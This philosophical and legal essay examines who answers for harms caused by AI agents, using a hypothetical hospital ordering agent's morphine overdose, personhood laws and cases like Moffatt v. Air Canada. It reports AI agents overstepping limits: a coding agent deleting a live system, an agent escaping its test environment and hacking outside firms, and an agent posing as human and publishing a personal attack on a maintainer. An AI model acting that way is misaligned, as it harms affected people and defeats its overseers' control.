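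In an open letter the following year, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics urged the Commission to reject the idea. They argued that it relied on an exaggerated view of what even the most advanced robots could do and drew too heavily on science fiction. They also thought no existing model of personhood would fit. Robots with the legal status of human beings would acquire human rights, such as a right to dignity, while robots with the status of companies would need human beings to represent and direct them. The argument about companies is a legal version of the objection from conscious members. It is weaker in law than in philosophy, because a legislature can create a kind of person that fits neither model. The Commission didn't take up the proposal, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

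Several American states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023. Utah's law, which AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) summarises, forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills of this kind in 12 states since 2022. Oklahoma's bill passed the House by 94 votes to 2 but stalled in the Senate, as HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) explains.

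Some of this legislation began as a reaction to legal rights for rivers. In 2024 voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. A state representative responded with a bill to deny legal status to nonhuman things, which lists AI alongside weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) notes that the list and definitions match those in Utah's law. Other sponsors have been more concerned that companies might try to blame accidents on their software. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that courts can already hold several parties responsible for a harm, and that ruling out liability for AI doesn't make any company more accountable.

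The bills in Ohio and Missouri would also declare that AI systems aren't conscious or sentient. Lawmakers can deny AI personhood without this declaration, just as they made companies legal persons without claiming that companies have experiences.

Delaware lawmakers are considering the opposite course, a new kind of entity called the Artificial Intelligence Company, which an AI agent would run. Stan (2026) reports in *Delaware AIC* that such a company could sign contracts, own property and be sued, within a supervised trial. In October, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee asked the governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In mid-November the plan was still a proposal.

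Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has sent the Senate a bill to create limited-liability companies run by AI systems. Despite headlines about firms without a human boss, the draft still requires a human in charge, as Lopez (2026) points out in *Milei Wants Argentina to Be the First Home for AI-Run Firms*. Critics quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) nevertheless warned in September that the bill would turn the country into a laboratory of artificial impunity.

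These two approaches may conflict less directly than they seem to. One definition in the Tennessee bill, as reproduced in LegiPlex's *Tennessee House Bill HB0849* (2025), includes a company as a "person" and excludes a machine. Its sponsor writes in Elect Michele's *Machines are tools people are persons* that the bill keeps accountability centred on human beings and doesn't change corporate law. An Artificial Intelligence Company from Delaware might therefore count as a person in Tennessee, even though the agent making all its decisions would not.

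## Does treating software as answerable let people escape blame?

A hospital that questions and suspends its ordering agent has visibly responded to the morphine overdose, so it may feel less pressure to ask what its managers and the vendor did wrong. But people can escape blame only if they deserve some, and Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine learns from experience, there may be nobody who deserves blame for what it does.

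### Why there might be nobody to blame

Matthias starts from the idea that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. With ordinary products, the instructions determine who has control. If you burn your house down with a candle that burned normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that.

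Machines that learn don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that chooses its route using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and records of how hard each crossing was. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't tell it to go that way. The programmer can say that the method was sensible and correctly coded, and that the vehicle went wrong because of things it learned after landing. In another example, a lift system learns a building's traffic by trial and error and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Even if the makers can prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, the system has to make mistakes first, so they must permit errors without knowing which ones will occur. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame them for a particular error that they could neither predict nor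 prevent. He also thinks we can't do without such machines, so he expects the gap to widen.

He concedes in a note that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling a lift without a proper warning. This concession is more important than he suggests. People would accuse the pharmacy vendor's engineers of selling a program that could change a drug's strength without asking anyone, which the engineers did control, rather than of choosing concentrated morphine on a particular night.

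### Answering for a risk

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes a similar reply to Matthias. A driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car at that moment, but he knew he might have a seizure and decided to drive anyway, so he is responsible for the injury. The driver in Johnson's example, who had a heart attack and ran a stop sign, had no such warning. Like the driver with epilepsy, people who use a learning machine can't predict exactly what will happen, but they usually know, or ought to know, what kinds of accident it might cause.

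One of Matthias's own examples fits this reply. A robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it gallops into a small child. Its makers may never have imagined that it would gallop, but they could have foreseen that a toy that runs around a flat might hit someone. Similarly, the vendor might not have guessed that its agent would come to prioritize early delivery over matching the strength. But the vendor knew the agent would choose substitutes, and a substitute of the wrong strength is an obvious danger.

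But knowing about a risk isn't enough to make someone blameworthy. Every careful driver knows that driving sometimes kills people. We blame the driver with epilepsy because we assume he took an unreasonable risk, and we might not blame him if his doctor had told him it was safe to drive. Suppose the pharmacy agent makes a dangerous substitution once in 100,000 orders, and the human buyers it replaced made one in every 20,000. The hospital then had a good reason to use the agent. The hospital could still be to blame for leaving out an easy precaution, such as having a pharmacist approve each change of strength. If it had taken every reasonable precaution and a patient had still come to harm in a way nobody could have foreseen, there might be nobody to blame. The chapter accepts that a gap can exist in such cases.

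### Too many people to question

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Maximilian Kiener argues that too many people being responsible is the real difficulty. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame the driver, but we would be appalled if he treated the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the child's parents an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best and couldn't have prevented it. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. People are answerable in this way for a harm, even if they weren't at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind.

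Smith and Shoemaker think people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgment. Kiener bases his broader view on Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when we fail to do what it requires. If I had a reason to take my children to the beach today and couldn't, I now have a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver had a reason to protect pedestrians but hit one, so he must do the next best thing, which includes explaining himself to the parents. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. The parents seem entitled to hear from the driver in particular, though a sceptic could say he owes them only kindness, as a bystander who saw the accident might.

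Kiener then imagines a self-driving car that speeds up whenever the road looks clear, and sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Its owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes, and neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused it. Kiener holds both the engineer and the owner answerable for the whole crash. He agrees with the philosopher Michael Zimmerman that responsibility isn't divided like a pie, so holding one more person responsible doesn't make the others less responsible.

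By this test, many people are answerable for the overdose. It would not have happened without the vendor's way of ranking products, the manager's decision to put both strengths on one list, the pharmacist's failure to read the label and the nurse's assumption about what was in the vial. All of them had duties to protect patients from drug errors. Even if the nurse did everything her training required, she would still owe the patient an account of what happened at the bedside.

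Kiener thinks this abundance creates a dilemma, because we can't in practice question everyone, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. He suggests that people in a suitable position could volunteer to take responsibility, so that others could fairly hold them answerable. The head of pharmacy could do this. In a long supply chain, though, each company may wait for another to volunteer. The dilemma seems less serious in a hospital, where an investigator could interview everyone within a week. It wouldn't be arbitrary to start with the manager and the pharmacist, since they seem to have been at fault.

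The agent also contributed to the harm, and perhaps its assigned task gave it a duty. It may still not be answerable, because Kiener's definition requires someone who can give the reasons that seemed to justify an act. But even if we counted the agent as answerable, everyone else would remain so, because Zimmerman holds, and Kiener agrees, that the presence of another wrongdoer excuses no one. If people escape blame because of the agent, it will be because others stop looking for more culprits once they have found one.

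### Words that suggest a mind

People may be more likely to stop looking if they think of the agent as a person. Anthropomorphism, or ascribing human traits to things, is built into the vocabulary of AI. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr points out that people speak of machines that learn, chatbots that hallucinate and AI companions. He warns that the more we humanise these systems, the more easily their makers can avoid responsibility.

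The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, whom Véliz quotes, calls some of these terms "linguistic Trojan horses" because they carry hidden human concepts that don't describe how the computer works. Someone who accepts that a weapon "decides" whom to attack may then assume that it weighed reasons, could have decided otherwise and is to blame if it decided badly. Véliz notes that even Sparrow, who denies that autonomous weapons can be morally responsible, writes that they choose their own targets.

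Dennett gave the best-known defence of talking this way. We can predict a chess program's next move much more quickly by supposing that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will do what makes sense given both than by tracing the currents in the computer or studying the code, though these would also work in principle. He calls this taking the intentional stance. Banning such talk from the pharmacy would be a mistake, because a technician who says "it thinks we're out of the usual strength" has a good idea of where to look for the fault, which may be a wrong stock count.

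But a description that helps us predict what software will do can leave an investigation incomplete. "The agent decided to order the stronger vials" helps us predict what it will do in the next shortage, but in an incident report the sentence can look like a complete explanation. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, find a similar problem with the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a person prompting every step. Philosophers who follow Kant use it for someone who can live by principles they have thought about and accepted. A company that attributes an accident to "autonomous behaviour" is right in the engineers' sense, but the phrase sounds like an excuse only in the philosophers' sense. Medsker and Virmani want such reports to name the human decisions that gave the system its permissions. The hospital could keep its sentence about the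 agent if the next one identified who had allowed it to change strengths without approval.

### Artefacts and the people who make them

Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson regard computers as artefacts, things that people make for their own purposes, and hold that people must answer for what their artefacts do. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, apply this view to government offices. They worry about "ethics sinks", in which officials mistake a machine for a moral agent and so don't notice that nobody is answering for a decision. They argue that AI doesn't make ethics sinks inevitable, because they come from choices about how to design and use a system. An office can instead keep clear lines of human accountability and make sure staff can check whether the system works.

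Schmitz and Bryson argue that penalties work on civil servants because people can't switch off their dislike of losing a job or going to prison. An operator can delete or rewrite whatever makes a program avoid penalties, perhaps within seconds, so nobody can rely on penalties to control it. Their argument doesn't depend on consciousness, which they think gets too much attention in this debate.

This is a good reason not to depend on deterrence, but the hospital can still protect patients by suspending the agent. Schmitz and Bryson would not call that holding the agent responsible, just as they would not say that someone who swats a fly is holding the fly responsible. But the committee also asks the agent to explain itself and checks the answer, which nobody does with a fly. Still, they are right to worry that a committee may believe it has dealt with the culprit when it has only adjusted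 a program.

Véliz fears that such mistakes will encourage recklessness. If designers and managers can pass the blame to an algorithm, they have less reason to be careful. Suppose a vendor could spend $200,000 on a check that would prevent dangerous substitutions, and that without it there is a 20 per cent chance of an accident costing $1.5 million. If the vendor has to pay for the accident, its expected loss without the check is 0.20 × $1.5 million = $300,000, so the check is worth buying. Now suppose a court assigns half the damages to the agent and takes that half from a fund that other people paid into. The vendor's expected loss falls to $150,000, and it saves money by leaving the check out.

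In this example, the harm comes from subtracting the agent's share from the vendor's. If the court ordered the hospital to suspend the agent and still charged the vendor the full $1.5 million, the vendor would have as much reason as before to buy the check.

### Blaming whoever was nearest

Blame can also shift the other way, from a machine and its makers to a person who happened to be nearby. Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming this person protects the technology and the company behind it.

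Medsker and Virmani see an example in an outage at Amazon in December 2025. The company's AI coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a fault in one of its cloud services. It deleted the live system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage that affected customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Amazon required two people to approve such changes, but it had written that rule for human engineers and never extended it to the agent. Narrower permissions would have prevented the failure, so Medsker and Virmani go too far in writing that no human could have prevented it. But setting those permissions may not have been the engineer's job, and the phrase "user error" makes it easy to overlook whoever had that job.

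Replying that people answer for the risks they take can make this problem worse. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* calls the user the most obvious culprit, such as someone riding in a self-driving car. That person may know that such cars sometimes hit cyclists, but has much less influence over how the car drives than the people who built it.

In the morphine case, reading the label was part of the pharmacist's job and would have been easy, so the pharmacist is not a clear example of a crumple zone. The example would be clearer if the hospital had doubled the number of deliveries when it introduced the agent, leaving the pharmacist ten seconds to check each box. Medsker and Virmani argue that human oversight is genuine only if the person learns why the system proposes an action, has time to think about it and has real power to stop it.

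### Whether blame really moves

People sometimes blame machines. Most players in the Robovie experiment held the robot at least partly accountable for miscounting, but participants in Lee and colleagues' laboratory study were unwilling to blame a robot. Human-like design may also matter. Schmitz and Bryson cite research in which human-like features and expressions of emotion had an especially strong influence on whether people gave a machine moral status. Giving a machine moral status is not quite the same as blaming it, since someone can feel sorry for a robot without thinking it did anything wrong.

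These findings don't show that people blame human beings any less. A player can hold Robovie accountable and still blame its programmer just as much. To test whether blame shifts, researchers could randomly assign people to read one of two versions of the morphine story. In one, the agent would have a name and apologise, and in the other it would be "the ordering software". Both groups would then rate how much they blamed each party, including the vendor, on a separate scale. If readers instead had to divide 100 points of blame, every point they gave to the agent would have to come from someone else, so the method itself would make blame appear to shift.

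One incident suggests how treating software as answerable might let people escape blame. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system for AI agents. The agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him or her. It presented itself online as human, which OpenClaw's default template encourages with the words "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone". For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments took the agent's side, mainly in discussions that linked directly to its blog. This is one person's estimate, and those commenters were defending the agent rather than blaming it, but they seem to have responded to the only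 party they could see.

Nguyen and colleagues, who also analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, argue that under some arrangements nobody can be accountable, however hard people try, unless the arrangements change. But in the OpenClaw case there was somebody to hold accountable. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes a responsibility gap from stepping in chewing gum, where the person who dropped the gum is to blame but left long ago. The unidentified operator was in a similar position, and a rule requiring every agent to carry its operator's name would have been enough to identify them.

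### The defence that the machine did it

After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. This was wrong, as another page of the website showed, and the airline refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

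The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, described Air Canada's argument as amounting to a claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. People often attribute this wording to the airline itself. Medsker and Virmani do so with the phrase "separate legal entity", as does a press report quoted in the Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for California legislators. According to the decision, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. This is a stranger argument, because it would also excuse the airline for what its human staff told customers. Employers normally have to answer for what their employees say in the course of their work, so the airline would probably still have lost if Rivers had treated the chatbot as an employee. He took the simpler view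 that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate.

California has since ruled out this kind of defence. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that it caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously. The bill, AB 316, became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1714.46*, 2025). The Senate Rules Committee knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully. The final text still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity", although business groups had feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system.

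If the injured patient sued in California, the vendor couldn't argue that the agent had ordered the vials on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would learn to do, which is essentially Matthias's argument, so the law doesn't guarantee that anyone will be liable. If a state allowed software to run a company with legal personhood, a vendor might also use the words "or entity" to blame that company.

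The European Commission is also questioning companies. In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office asked both companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, but that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

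Reports of these incidents describe agents that "escaped" and "hacked" other firms, which is the kind of language Sharkey distrusts. That language hasn't stopped the Commission from asking about human decisions, namely how the companies secured, tested and monitored their models.

### Adding accountability without taking any away

Holding an agent functionally accountable doesn't have to replace human accountability. It doesn't imply that the agent deserves blame, so it gives nobody a reason to blame people less. Calling the agent morally accountable would be riskier. If a nurse deliberately poisons a patient, a hospital that hired and supervised her carefully may escape blame entirely. Zimmerman is right that one person's guilt doesn't excuse another who also did wrong, but this hospital did nothing wrong. If the pharmacy agent could make its own choice as the nurse did, the vendor might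 sometimes have a similar defence. The vendor doesn't gain that defence merely because a hospital has questioned the agent and suspended it.

The hospital could therefore make it a rule to judge each person and company as if the agent could bear no blame, and decide separately what to do about the agent. The agent's conduct would still be evidence. Managers would have less of an excuse for leaving it alone if they knew it had changed strengths before, and more of one if it had never done anything similar in years of use. The hospital would be asking what people knew and did, and nobody could answer just by saying that the agent did it.

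To protect people like the pharmacist, the hospital would also need a rule that nobody is blamed for missing an agent's mistake unless they had the information, time and authority to stop it. If the pharmacist didn't read the label because managers had told staff that the agent checked strengths, the pharmacist has a valid excuse, and the hospital should question the managers next. It might find that nobody should have acted differently, and so nobody is to blame. Someone would still owe the patient an explanation, which the head of pharmacy could volunteer to give.

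Money is harder to keep separate, because compensation does get divided among those who pay it. Suppose the patient is owed $1.5 million and receives $100,000 from a fund attached to the agent. The vendor will then have to pay only $1.4 million, since courts don't usually compensate people twice for the same injury. If other customers paid into the fund, they have covered part of the cost of the vendor's carelessness. After insurers pay a claim, they can often recover the money from whoever was at fault. The agent's fund could do the same, paying the patient immediately and then collecting the $100,000 from the vendor.

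## Does holding an agent answerable treat it as a mere means?

When a hospital questions its ordering agent after an overdose and then limits the agent's authority, it does so to protect patients, not for the agent's sake. If managers treated a pharmacist this way, praising and reprimanding her only to steer her conduct, she could complain that they were using her. Yet some philosophers have thought that praise and blame between people are essentially a way of steering conduct.

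### Praise and blame as influence

Moritz Schlick, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, thought that the old problem of free will came from confusion about words such as "freedom" (Bonicalzi 2024, *Free Will A Pseudo Problem*). *Accountability (II)* (Bennett 2008) sets out one part of that problem, which concerns excuses. We don't blame a murderer whose brain tumour made the killing almost certain, because he couldn't have decided otherwise. But if earlier events cause everything that happens, they also settled what every other murderer decided. The puzzle is why a tumour excuses someone when an ordinary brain doesn't.

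Schlick saw blame as a way of influencing conduct. On his view, threatening the man with the tumour is no use, because threats would not have stopped him. The same goes for babies and people under torture. An ordinary thief might have left the money alone if he had expected trouble, so blaming him may do some good. J. J. C. Smart gave a similar account in 1961, with the example of Tommy, a schoolboy who hasn't done his homework. If Tommy isn't clever enough to do it, threatening him is pointless, but if he is lazy, a threat may work.

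Bennett accepts that this theory draws the line between the responsible and the excused in about the right place. It also explains why the line falls there, without relying on a mysterious sense of "could have". He still thinks the theory is wrong about what blame is.

### Carrots and sticks

Bennett's example of someone who applies moral pressure as a kind of therapy clarifies Wallace's objection that such theories reduce blame to carrots and sticks. This therapist may have to pretend to be angry but can be cheerful underneath, whereas blame involves some real hostility. Schlick's followers may reply that we would be better off without the hostility. Bennett answers that by the same reasoning we should give up gratitude and admiration too. You aren't grateful to a friend who visits you in hospital if you thank her only so that she will come again.

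Strawson was more concerned with the person being blamed or punished. He thought people recoil from the theory because it presents punishment and condemnation solely as "instruments of policy", which offends the humanity of the offender. He also doubted that we could confine this approach to offenders, writing "If to all offenders, then to all mankind." He thought the advice to manage everyone this way could be meant only for people in power. He didn't deny that blame regulates behaviour, but he objected that the theory ignores why people blame one another, which is that they care how others regard them.

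Suppose a manager reprimands a pharmacist for not reading a label, and she replies that she had only ten seconds to check each box. If the manager wants only better conduct, her excuse matters only if it affects whether the reprimand will work. The manager could believe her and still reprimand her, because fear makes pharmacists read more labels.

### Influence through reasons

Vargas and McGeer also justify blame by its effects, but the effect they cite is greater sensitivity to moral reasons. In Vargas's version, this effect justifies the practice as a whole rather than each act of blame. John Rawls drew a similar distinction for punishment in 1955. Legislators may set up courts to reduce theft, but a judge sends a thief to prison because he stole. Similarly, the manager should blame the pharmacist only if she neglected patients. If her excuse is true, the manager should not blame her,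 even if a reprimand would have done some good.

McGeer's *Scaffolding agency* requires a responsible agent to be susceptible to reactive attitudes "experienced as a form of moral address" (quoted in Gogoshin 2023, *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility*). A buzzer that went off whenever the pharmacist skipped a label would influence her without addressing her. The word "experienced" might exclude any system that feels nothing, or it might mean only that the agent takes blame as a demand, in which case an unfeeling system might qualify.

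Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, doubts that blame directly improves anyone's grasp of moral reasons. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house, but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. He learns from his friend's resentment that he now owes an apology, but breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend hadn't minded. The resentment also stings, which gives him a selfish reason to keep his promises and may even distract him from the moral one. Gogoshin concludes that blame directly influences only behaviour.

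But the man may have known he had promised and still not thought about what it would be like for his friend to carry a sofa downstairs alone. An angry phone call could make him think about it. Blame can therefore draw someone's attention to a reason they knew but neglected, though how often it does is an empirical question.

Vargas and McGeer have a good answer to the charge that blame manages people as objects. A manager who blames the pharmacist for what she did, tells her why, and would stop if her excuse proved true is treating her as someone who can understand and reply. It is less clear that the good effects of blame explain why she is owed this treatment. If a drug made people more sensitive to moral reasons than blame could, and that sensitivity were all that mattered, the hospital should slip the drug into the staff's coffee. Most people would think this wronged the staff, even if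 it improved them, because it gave them no chance to object. So the effects of blame may justify having the practice, but we need some other reason to insist that it appeal to people's judgment.

### Kant's rule

In 1785, Immanuel Kant argued that we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, merely as a means, but always at the same time as an end. This principle allows some uses of other people. A customer uses a baker to get bread, for example, but the baker agrees to the sale for her own reasons. Kant's example of a wrong is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. The lender can't agree to what is really happening, because the trick works only if he doesn't know about it.

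According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame*, Kantians think that praise and blame recognise a person's dignity as a rational agent, so for them blame can be a form of respect. On this view, asking a pharmacist to answer for what she did is almost the opposite of using her as a mere means, provided that her answer can make a difference.

Nobody wrongs a hammer by using it merely as a means. If the pharmacy agent has no ends of its own, the hospital can't wrong it by suspending it for the patients' sake, or even by making it a scapegoat, though scapegoating it might wrong other people. The agent has the goal of keeping the shelves full in much the same sense that a thermostat has a goal, but for Kant, a being has ends of its own only if it can set them by its own reason.

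A more capable system might be different, because Kant based dignity on reason, not feeling. Leibo and colleagues point out that he thought we have no direct duties to animals, because he took them to lack reason, and that we should treat them well mainly because cruelty to them can make us cruel to people. A moral zombie that worked out moral principles and acted on them might therefore count as an end in itself, while a dog in pain would not. Someone who thinks suffering is what matters would say the opposite.

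Semler sees that her argument raises this question. Philosophers have traditionally assumed that every moral agent is also a moral patient. But if only conscious beings can be moral patients, an unconscious robot could be a moral agent that nobody can wrong. In a hospital, for example, it could have a duty to care for people who owed it nothing. She adds that some theories of moral patiency don't require consciousness, and under those theories the robot would have some moral status and some rights.

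A hospital may not know which theory is right or be sure that its agent feels nothing, but it can still take simple precautions. Suppose the vendor could correct the fault equally well by adding an approval step or by putting the agent through 10,000 simulated overdoses, each ending in a severe penalty. The approval step would be the better choice. But it would be much harder to justify leaving a dangerous agent in charge of morphine on the grounds that suspending it might wrong it. If the agent turned out to be a moral patient, the hospital could still hold it answerable, as it does its staff, but would owe it a fair hearing and a proportionate response.

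### Duties without rights

Gogoshin's 2021 paper describes members of the moral community who might have duties but no rights. The argument starts from how people hold one another responsible. We can't observe other people's reasons, and we rarely ask why someone did the right thing. If a man helps a stranger to impress bystanders, we usually praise him anyway. When we ask wrongdoers for their reasons, they often make up a justification. We also reward and punish children until they behave well without rewards or punishments. Gogoshin describes this as programming one another, and concludes that our practices require only the ability to behave reliably according to moral norms. A robot with that ability would be morally responsible. If the moral community consists of those who are responsible, as Strawson's followers hold, the robot would belong to it.

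Gogoshin doesn't think such a robot would be morally autonomous, because it wouldn't give itself the moral law. But Strawson wrote elsewhere that morality, at its most basic, is a set of rules that no society could exist without, and a robot could observe those rules.

Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the ability that responsibility requires. Oddly, this would make a swindler less responsible the more people he cheated. The argument also infers too quickly what we care about from what we can observe. If someone steps on my hand, I look at his face and at what he does next because I want to know whether he meant it.

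Even if Gogoshin's argument succeeds, it isn't meant to show that these robots would have the rights that other members may have as sentient beings or persons. History makes this arrangement look sinister. Leibo and colleagues' precedent for ownerless agents is the escaped slaves whom courts treated as quasi-persons in order to hold them responsible. Similarly, under ordinary slave law in the American South, courts could hang an enslaved man for murder, which implied that he could understand and obey the law. But they generally wouldn't let him testify against a white person or enforce a contract. Virginia compensated the owners of enslaved people it executed.

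Enslaved people could suffer, had their own plans and knew that they were being wronged. They had claims on others that the law did not recognise. If a system is not conscious and has no other basis for being a moral patient, a law that gives it duties but no rights doesn't deny it anything it is owed. People escaped from slavery because they wanted to be free, whereas an "escaped" program may be just one that nobody controls.

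The example is more awkward for Leibo and colleagues' own theory. They regard dignity as a status that communities confer, and the ban on treating people as mere means as a valuable social invention. They think societies learned from painful experience how easily people justify cruelty once they describe others as tools. But slave-owning communities hadn't conferred this status on the people they enslaved, and abolitionists said those communities were mistaken. Leibo and colleagues could reply that abolitionists persuaded others to adopt a better way of talking. They would then have to explain why it was better, and the obvious explanation is that enslaved people suffered and wanted to be free, whatever status the community gave them.

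Courts that won't hear the accused also make more mistakes. A hospital might therefore let its agent submit evidence before the committee rules, and let a second reviewer reconsider the ruling. These procedures would resemble a defendant's rights, but the hospital would grant them because they help it find faults. If the agent isn't a moral patient, the hospital could withdraw them without wronging the agent.

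### Correction or repair

Suppose the committee asks the vendor to retrain the agent. Engineers give the model thousands of imaginary drug shortages and score its orders, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make high-scoring orders more likely. Leibo and colleagues compare this with assigning blame in an organisation, because in both cases the correction has to reach the part that caused the error. Gogoshin suggests that a robot could also learn directly from people's negative reactions. But a mechanic who adjusts a car's brakes after a crash also corrects the part that failed, without holding the brakes answerable.

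The difference between holding an agent answerable and repairing it depends more on whether the agent's account could have changed the outcome. It can't be that retraining alters the agent's insides, since a conversation also alters a pharmacist's brain. Suppose the agent points out that the hospital put both strengths of morphine on one approved list. If the committee then separates the lists and leaves the agent alone, it has treated the agent's answer as a reason to act. If the vendor would have retrained the agent whatever it said at the hearing, the retraining was a repair.

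What the agent learns also matters. After retraining, it might refuse every change of strength, even those a pharmacist had approved. That would suggest it had learned to avoid a type of order without understanding why the first one was dangerous. If the engineers had scored its explanations as well as its orders, it might keep making bad orders and defend them more persuasively. An agent that understood the danger would take more care with other drugs too, but would accept a stronger drug once someone had warned the nurses.

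Strawson's remarks about children suggest that training can gradually turn into accountability. Parents can't treat a small child wholly as an object of training or wholly as a responsible person. They scold her partly as a rehearsal for real blame, and over the years the scolding becomes real blame. Strawson also mentions psychoanalysts, who suspend their ordinary reactions to a patient in the hope that this will become unnecessary. A vendor that expects to retrain its agent every month has no such hope, but one trying to build an agent it could correct by argument alone would be closer to the parents.

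If the hospital could retrain a pharmacist while she slept, so that she woke up more careful about labels, doing so would wrong her for the same reason as the drug in the coffee. Repairing software that has no interests wrongs nobody, and it may protect patients better than a hearing would. If 20 hospitals use copies of the agent, the vendor can retrain all of them after one bad order. That is sensible for copies with the same fault, but we don't hold people answerable that way, since nobody would discipline 19 pharmacists for another pharmacist's mistake.

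### The staff and the patient

The hospital might find this way of dealing with errors convenient enough to use on its staff. A computer could lower a pharmacist's score whenever she missed a label, and remove some of her duties when the score fell too far. If she had only ten seconds to check each box, she would have a good excuse but no one to explain it to. She would then have received less consideration than the agent, which at least had a hearing.

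Gogoshin thinks rewards and penalties can't by themselves produce people who act for moral reasons, and wants other practices that would help people develop moral autonomy. An automatic score would not help them do so, even if it resembles the way people, according to Gogoshin, already program one another.

Treating people impersonally doesn't always wrong them. Bennett suggests that judges and officials may need to keep resentment out of criminal punishment. Hospitals and airlines often investigate errors without blaming anyone, because frightened staff hide their mistakes. Such an investigation respects the staff if investigators ask them what happened and are willing to change the work schedule if the answers show that it contributed to the error.

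Habits may also spread in the other direction, from how people treat machines to how they treat one another. Leibo and colleagues describe American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who gave names and battlefield promotions to robots called Packbots, and risked their lives to protect them. The soldiers knew the robots couldn't suffer. Leibo and colleagues compare their motive to Kant's reason for being kind to animals, since letting the unit's mascot come to harm would have reflected badly on them as soldiers. This may be a reason not to let staff scream at the pharmacy agent all day. But the soldiers' attachment doesn't show that people who abuse machines go on to mistreat people, and it could have led a soldier to die protecting a machine.

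The hospital can also use the injured patient, by offering the agent's suspension in place of an apology or compensation. Gogoshin accepts that blaming a robot could create a "blame vacuum", because the robot can't feel the sting of blame, feel guilty or be forgiven. In Strawson's account, someone who asks for forgiveness admits to having shown an attitude that others could properly resent, and gives it up. The agent could give up its preference for early delivery, but if that preference never expressed an attitude towards the patient, the patient has nothing to forgive.

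The vendor could program the agent to apologise, and the patient might find this comforting. But if the comfort depended on the patient falsely believing that the agent was sorry, the hospital would be acting like Kant's borrower, whose trick works only on someone who doesn't understand it.

Gogoshin proposes "alternative accountability structures", meaning institutions that meet the obligations a wrongdoer can't. They would also serve people harmed by other humans. For example, someone harmed by a person with a severe addiction may never get an apology or compensation from them. After the overdose, such an institution could explain what happened, pay for the patient's care, and have a person with authority over the ordering system apologise. It could also mention the agent's suspension, but in terms that would reassure someone who knew the agent felt nothing. For instance, it could say that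 the program can no longer order morphine without a pharmacist's approval.
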